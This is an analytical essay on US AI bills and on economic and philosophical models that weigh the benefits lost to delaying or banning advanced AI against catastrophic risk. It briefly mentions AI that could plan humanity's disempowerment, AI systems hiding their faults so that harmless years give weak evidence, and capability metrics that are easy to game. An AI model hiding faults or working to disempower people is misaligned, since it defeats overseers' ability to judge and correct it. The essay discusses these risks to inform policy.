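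The bill might sacrifice few benefits compared with present practice, since Hashim and colleagues write that it would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. It could also prevent a more harmful kind of intervention. According to Rep. Lieu's office, the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because they were so good at hacking. Shutting down a model hurts people who have already built their work around it, and refusing approval before release would avoid that harm.

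Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have introduced a bill that would require AI developers to be able to shut their systems down. Users would lose nothing until a shutdown happened. Their loss would then depend on whether a comparable model was still available. A company that could switch to a competing model within a day would lose little, but one that had built its products around the withdrawn model could lose months of work.

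Patel raises the more serious objection to approval, that officials would abuse the power. Users would lose any model that officials refused for political reasons, and the approved models might avoid criticizing the government, but no one can quantify either harm.

Precise wording helps somewhat. The July text of Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* defined a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage. This is much less vague than the terms Patel complains of, but officials would still have to predict whether a model could cause harm on that scale, and reasonable experts disagree about such predictions. Agreeing on terms is also slow. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks still had no settled definition of a "critical" incident four years after Congress passed it.

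### Limits on how fast AI improves

The SAFE AI Act would let the government control the pace of AI progress. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a draft on 2 December, and Maloy is the only Republican sponsor of any of the three main bills. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions against third parties. CAISI could also make companies keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limits on what goes into developing a model.

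A limit on the pace costs little at first and more later. If AI progressed at a fraction *r* of its usual speed, a benefit that would have arrived after *t* years would be late by:

Delay = t × (1/r − 1)

At half speed, a benefit one year away would come a year late, and one five years away would come five years late. At three-quarters speed, the delays would be 4 months and 20 months. A one-year pause would delay both by about a year. A mild limit that lasts a decade can therefore delay some benefits more than a one-year pause, even though the pause sounds much harsher.

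These figures assume that the benefit depends only on better models. If patients are waiting for a clinical trial, or a school has not yet trained its teachers, slower progress in models might not delay the benefit.

The draft also lets CAISI require "meaningful human oversight" of AI development. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. People who expect AI to cure most diseases within a few years often expect it to improve itself first, so such a ban would most affect the forecasts of the largest and fastest benefits. The ban would hardly affect the benefits that Codreanu and colleagues measured. The draft lets CAISI set limits without saying how strict they should be, so any estimate of the total benefits lost is a guess.

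None of that cost would arise soon. Most measures would take effect only after 18 months, so they would have started in June 2028 even if Congress had passed the draft on the day of its release. The emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, describes them as "targeted" and meant for serious and immediate danger. It also calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could add stricter rules. Companies might then have to meet several sets of requirements, and a product might reach some states late or not at all.

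On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, which builds frontier models, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Users would lose almost nothing if it could do so quickly, but if no company could, the limit would become a ban on anything more capable. Altman and Brockman accept that possibility, saying they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

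One proposal was to measure models' ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expects it to push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. If he is right, models would keep improving in other ways under a limit on perplexity, so the limit would deprive users of little but also offer little protection.

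Congress could also start with monitoring alone. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems develop their successors, according to the office of Rep. Whitesides, one of the bill's sponsors. The bill is a response to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Monitoring would not delay any benefits, and it would give a later government better evidence for deciding whether to impose a limit.

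### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The strictest proposal, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules and a review process. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

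The benefits a ban would sacrifice depend heavily on how it defines superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, counts a system as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It also includes any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

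The word "match" makes the second test very broad. The summary does not specify whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert, or how many tasks count as a broad range. Today's best models already outperform most people at many kinds of writing, programming and mathematics. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) similarly objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

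If courts agreed, the ban on deploying such systems would take away models that people already use. Scientists could lose much of the seven hours a week that AI now saves them, as suddenly as Sri Lanka's farmers lost their fertilizer. Older models would make up for part of the loss if they were weak enough to be legal, and so would specialised systems like those used to discover rentosertib.

Sanders and Casar probably do not intend to remove all of today's leading models, since a bill that did so would not need a separate pause on developing new ones. A narrower definition could fix the problem, for instance by covering only systems that outperform the best human experts at nearly everything. People would then keep today's models, but they would not get better ones until the regulator was ready, which could take years. They would never get any benefits that only superintelligence could provide.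 Those benefits could be enormous or nonexistent, and existing evidence cannot narrow the range much.

### A one-year delay in numbers

Suppose a law stopped developers from releasing anything more capable than today's best models for one year, while existing models stayed in use. The scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues now save about 7 hours a week with AI. Suppose also that, without the law, this would rise steadily to 14 hours by the end of the year, averaging 10.5. The doubling is hypothetical, but the same calculation applies to other growth rates.

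Some of that growth would come from new frontier models, which the law would stop. The rest would come from lower prices and from scientists learning to use existing models better, which could continue. The loss depends on the split:

| Share of growth that needs new frontier models | Average hours saved per week during the delay | Hours lost per week | Share of the year's benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
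| 25% | 9.6 | 0.9 | 8% |
| 50% | 8.75 | 1.75 | 17% |
| 75% | 7.9 | 2.6 | 25% |
| 100% | 7 | 3.5 | 33% |

Removing AI altogether would eliminate all 10.5 hours. On these assumptions, the delay would reduce the year's total benefit by at most a third, and probably less. The mixed results in software and education suggest that much of the growth will come from using models better, but choosing a row is a judgement.

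The result depends heavily on how fast AI's benefits would otherwise grow. If they would grow tenfold during the year, the worst case rises from 33 percent to 82 percent, so anyone who expects explosive progress has good reason to think a pause would give up large benefits.

Falling prices are an important benefit that would continue under the proposed controls. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a laboratory that can afford 1,000 runs of a task today could afford 13,000 a year later.

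But many of the savings come from new models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15 percent of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A law against all new models would have kept Sol off the market. If new models contribute as large a factor to the 13-fold fall in prices as everything else combined, prices under such a law would fall only about 3.6-fold (the square root of 13), and the laboratory could afford 3,600 runs. A law that limited ability but allowed cheaper models below the limit would avoid most of this loss.

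The total loss depends more on what happens after the one-year delay than on the delay itself. If developers kept working during the delay, they could release their waiting models as soon as it ended. A scientist for whom half the growth in time saved depends on new models would then have lost about 84 hours over 48 working weeks. If the law also stopped research, that scientist would end the year saving 3.5 fewer hours a week than without the delay. If progress then resumed at its old rate, the scientist would lose 168 hours every year until better models stopped saving much more time.

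Deaths caused by a delay are harder to make up for than lost hours. If a drug that would save 50,000 lives a year arrives a year late, 50,000 people die who would have lived. But delaying AI models by a year would not necessarily delay a drug by a year. A laboratory that already has two years' worth of untested ideas would keep testing at the same speed and lose only the chance to test better ones. Extra hypotheses would help that laboratory less, just as extra nitrogen helps less on a field that already has plenty.

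### If other countries carry on

The example assumes that nobody else releases a better model during the year. If only the United States imposed the delay, foreign developers could release one. Suppose they are 4 to 7 months behind, the gap that AISI found in open-weight models' cyberattack capabilities. If they kept up their pace, they would catch up in that time and lead for the remaining 5 to 8 months.

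Unless the law forbade it, American scientists could then use the foreign models and would lose fewer hours than in the table. But the government would have failed to prevent the danger it was worried about, and American companies would have lost customers and perhaps their lead.

Sanders and Casar want to seek agreements that would stop superintelligence from being developed anywhere, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. If the delay were worldwide, users could not turn to a foreign model, so they would bear the full loss of benefits.

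## Economic models of benefit against catastrophic risk

A delay that causes deaths can still be worthwhile if it prevents enough harm. Economists and philosophers have built models to compare the deaths with the harm prevented, with very different results. In one version of a model by the economist Charles Jones, people should accept a one-in-three chance of human extinction in exchange for faster growth, but changing one number in the model lowers the acceptable chance to 2 percent.

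### The simplest rule

A restriction is worthwhile if:

(p₀ − p₁) × H > B + C

- p₀ is the probability of the harm without the restriction, and p₁ the probability with it.
- H is the size of the harm.
- B is the marginal benefit people forfeit.
- C is the restriction's own cost, including inspectors, paperwork and side effects such as abuse of power.

All the amounts must be in the same unit, and lives are the simplest, though crude.

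Suppose that in 1919 the Allies wanted to prevent another war that would kill 10 million people. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Measure | Fall in the chance of war | Expected lives saved | B | C | Worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close Oppau and Leuna | 0.5 points | 50,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | Yes |
| Close all German nitrogen works | 3 points | 300,000 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | No |
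| Close them all and guarantee imports | 3 points | 300,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | Yes |

Closing every nitrogen fertilizer plant prevents six times as much harm as closing two, but it fails the test of benefits against risks because farmers have no replacement fertilizer. The same closures pass if imports are guaranteed, which the Allies made a condition in 1946.

Suppose a one-year delay in releasing better AI models would prevent them from averting a tenth of that year's 60 million deaths, so B is 6 million lives, and let C be 400,000. Since extinction would kill 8 billion people, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.08 percentage points, or 1 in 1,250. A permanent ban would lose 6 million lives every year, or 600 million over a century, so to be worthwhile it would have to lower the chance by about 7.5 percentage points.

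Applying the rule requires estimates that nobody has, especially of how much a delay would reduce the risk. The rule also provides no way to compare higher incomes with lives.

### Jones: growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, makes that comparison with a utility function, a formula for how much people value what they consume:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1

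Here c is a person's consumption, and the curvature γ (gamma) determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The constant ū makes being alive better than being dead, which has a utility of zero.

In Jones's simple model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but also has a fixed chance of killing everyone each year. To decide whether to run it for another year, people compare the extra growth with the risk multiplied by the value of a year of life, which Jones puts at about $250,000 for an average American, or six times yearly consumption. If the risk is 1 percent, the expected loss is 6 percent of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain, so they should start. If the risk is 2 percent, the expected loss rises to 12 percent and they should never start.

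If they do start, they eventually stop, because a year of life becomes more valuable as people get richer. With a 1 percent yearly risk, they stop when it is worth ten times their consumption:

| γ | Years of running the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Jones says he made up the yearly risks. He prefers a γ above 1, which is also common in economics, because he finds the implication of a lower value unappealing. With γ at 1 or below, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction.

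The answer also depends on how much the person deciding consumes. With γ at 2, an average American should reject the AI that has a 2 percent yearly risk, but someone who consumes half as much should accept it. A year of that person's life is worth only 2.5 times their annual consumption, so the risk amounts to an expected loss of 5 percent of that consumption.

### Why longer lives count for more

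In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
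| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, halving the death rate matters far more than making everyone infinitely rich. With γ at 2, utility can never exceed 7, and today's average American is already at 6. Infinite wealth would close that gap, which is one-seventh of the maximum, but ordinary growth would in effect close half of it anyway. The additional gain from infinite wealth is therefore one-fourteenth of the maximum, the 7.1 percent in the table.

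The benefit of longer lives has no such ceiling. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, which makes the future about a third more valuable after discounting. That gain alone justifies an extinction risk of about 25 percent. Jones says mortality and extinction are in the same units, since both concern whether a person is alive.

In Jones's model, putting more weight on the distant future lowers the acceptable risk if AI only makes people richer. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk to about 91 percent. This result is fragile because Jones chose a discount rate that makes the long-lived future almost infinitely valuable.

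His model also leaves out two considerations that favour caution. In the model, people can't reduce the risk by waiting or by investing in safety, and a 10 percent chance of extinction counts the same as the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, because no one would be left to rebuild. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended the model to include pauses. After correcting a coding error in 2025, he found that a pause was the best choice in some cases.

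### Acemoglu and Lensman: faster progress, slower adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly different sectors should adopt a technology that may prove harmful. They find that if the damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

A simplified example shows why. A technology provides a benefit worth 100 a year, growing as the technology improves. Each year there is a 5 percent chance that the benefit ends and permanent damage begins, and the damage grows at the same rate. People discount the future by 5 percent a year. They should use the technology only if the yearly damage, measured at today's productivity, is below:

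100 × (discount rate − growth rate) / yearly chance of disaster

The limit falls from 60 at 2 percent growth to 20 at 4 percent. The higher rate makes the benefit a third more valuable but quadruples the expected damage, because the damage lasts forever and has longer to grow than the benefit. *Online Appendix* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) derives a threshold that also depends on the difference between the discount rate and the technology's growth rate.

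The result depends heavily on irreversibility. If users could safely return to the old technology in four disasters out of five, the limit at 4 percent growth would rise from 20 to 100. The result also depends on the damage growing with productivity. If the worst possible damage stayed the same size, a more productive technology should be adopted faster.

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger over time. Suppose people think there is a 50 percent chance that a technology is dangerous, and that if it is, the danger has a 10 percent chance of becoming apparent each year. After ten harmless years, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 26 percent. The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster. But harmless years are weak evidence if an AI system can hide its faults, as Paul Christiano fears.

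Companies that don't pay for the damage they cause will adopt the technology too quickly. A single rule for every sector helps but usually isn't enough, because some sectors could do much more damage than others. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that the best policy might be a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions in particular sectors.

Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, also models how society learns about harm, but he finds that liability after harm occurs often works better than restrictions in advance. Liability can't help with extinction, though, because no one would survive to sue.

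### Bostrom: the lives lost to delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped make the dangers of superintelligence widely known with a 2014 book. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts the roughly 170,000 people who die each day while the world waits for superintelligence. He compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

He considers only people alive today and gives them an average of 40 more years. If superintelligence succeeded, it might cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then give people a higher life expectancy than never launching it, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent (1 − 40/1,400). If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

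People can also launch it later, when safety research has lowered the risk. Bostrom's formula for the best delay is:

t = (1/r) × ln[ p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

Here p is the risk of catastrophe today and r is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ (1/40) before a successful launch and m₁ (1/1,400) after it. If the logarithm is negative, the best delay is zero.

If the initial risk of catastrophe is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 8 months. Waiting for the first year lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points. But people also have a 2.5 percent chance of dying that year, before a launch that has an 80 percent chance of success, so the expected loss from waiting is about the same.

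The 2.5 percent death rate is too high for a short delay. Only about 0.75 percent of the world's people die in a year, because most are far from old age. Using the actual death rate in Bostrom's formula raises the best delay from 8 months to about 11 years, or somewhat less because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. His conclusion that short delays are usually best therefore depends partly on an assumption made for mathematical convenience.

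In a more detailed version, safety research speeds up once developers have a system ready to launch, because they can study the system itself. Bostrom concludes that it may be best to reach that point quickly and then pause, often for months or a few years. He also warns that a pause could shift development to less careful countries, create a powerful enforcement agency, or become a permanent ban. He does not present his results as a policy recommendation.

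### Objections to Bostrom's paper

The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects most strongly to the exclusion of future generations. He thinks most people would refuse a very long life if it came with even a 1 percent chance of everyone dying. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence, and he criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

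Bostrom answered other critics in the comments on the paper at GreaterWrong. Jan Kulveit wrote that people care about things beyond the length and quality of their own lives, such as whether their children are happy and whether humanity survives. Another reader pointed out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom agreed that people have these wider concerns, but defended the paper as a study of one part of ethics and said he would not endorse it as a complete view.

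Another reader calculated how much it matters that the paper excludes future people. If people were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations, the 8-month delay would become 11 years. This is a modest sacrifice by the paper's own standards, since they could still expect to live about 1,000 years.

Critics also point out that Bostrom gives no probability that medicine will greatly extend life without superintelligence. If medicine does, much of the benefit he counts would arrive anyway, so launching early would add less. He accepts that such a breakthrough could justify a much longer wait.

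### Which assumptions matter

Bostrom's formula makes it possible to compare the main disagreements. The table starts with a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year and changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Best delay |
|---|---|
| No change | 8 months |
| The initial risk is 5% | None |
| The initial risk is 50% | 9 years |
| Research lowers the risk by only 1% a year | None |
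| Research halves the risk each year | 2.6 years |
| People could fully undo half of all failures | None |
| Only humanity's survival counts, and other dangers threaten it by 1% a year | 8 years |
| The same, but other dangers threaten it by 0.1% a year | 29 years |

The best time to launch depends heavily on the initial risk and on whether delay lowers it. Someone who expects a 50 percent risk but no useful safety research has no reason to wait a few years, so the choice is between launching now and never launching. Even people who fear catastrophe should oppose a pause that would make the eventual launch more dangerous, for example by giving the lead to a careless rival.

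The last two rows give full weight to future people. Individual deaths during the delay no longer count, and the only downside of waiting is that something else might destroy humanity first. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) uses this approach and still finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational. The essay *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* disputes the idea that risks to humanity's existence carry extraordinary moral weight. More data about AI could narrow the disagreement about risk, but it can't settle this moral disagreement.

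### The option value of waiting

Waiting has option value if people might learn something that would change their decision. Suppose an AI system has an 80 percent chance of bringing a benefit of 100 and a 20 percent chance of causing a permanent loss of 300. Waiting a year reduces the benefit to 95.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Launch now | 80 − 60 = 20 |
| Wait, with a perfect safety test | 76 − 0 = 76 |
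| Wait, with a test that catches half of dangerous systems | 76 − 30 = 46 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 76 − 60 = 16 |
| Launch now, if people can stop a failure at a loss of 10 | 80 − 2 = 78 |

Delaying a technology's launch is worthwhile if it allows even a mediocre test, but wasteful if people learn nothing from the delay. If failures are easy to stop, the best choice is to launch the technology and learn from experience.

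Evidence can also justify an earlier launch. Bostrom added safety tests to eight scenarios. The tests lengthened the average wait in four and shortened it in the other four. The expected outcome improved in all eight, but the gains were at most 4 percent because he assumed that the tests were infrequent and not very sensitive.

Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, argue that if transformative AI is possible, governments should make radical efforts to keep their options open. A temporary pause with a fixed end lets governments still choose between allowing the technology and forbidding it, while a permanent ban rules out allowing it and an irreversible launch rules out forbidding it. Inspectors and emergency powers to stop a model are useful whether governments allow the technology or forbid it.

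### What a larger benefit changes

Under the simplest rule, doubling the marginal benefit nearly doubles the reduction in risk that a restriction must achieve to be justified. A larger total benefit doesn't change the required reduction if people would keep the additional benefit despite the restriction.

In Bostrom's model a larger benefit is a strong argument against a permanent ban but a surprisingly weak one against a delay. With a 20 percent initial risk that falls by a tenth each year, his formulas give:

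| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 11 years |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 8 months |
| Unlimited | Anything below 100% | 5 months |

Extending life from 1,400 years to an unlimited span shortens the best delay by only three months. A failed launch would destroy the chance of that longer life, so people still have good reason to wait while the risk is falling quickly.

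In Jones's model, how much extra risk a larger benefit justifies depends on the kind of benefit. With γ at 2, going from 10 percent growth to infinite wealth raises the acceptable risk by only about 2 percentage points, while halving the death rate raises it by 24 points. People become more cautious once they have benefited, because they have more to lose. A society that AI had already made 57 percent richer should stop taking a yearly risk it was right to accept when it was poorer.

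Acemoglu and Lensman provide the clearest case in which a larger benefit calls for more caution: the damage is irreversible and grows with the technology's productivity. Jones makes the related argument that AI is most likely to threaten human survival if it is also powerful enough to transform living standards. Anyone who forecasts enormous benefits because AI will be far more capable than people should also raise their estimate of the danger. The link between benefit and danger was much weaker for ammonia, which never threatened humanity's survival.
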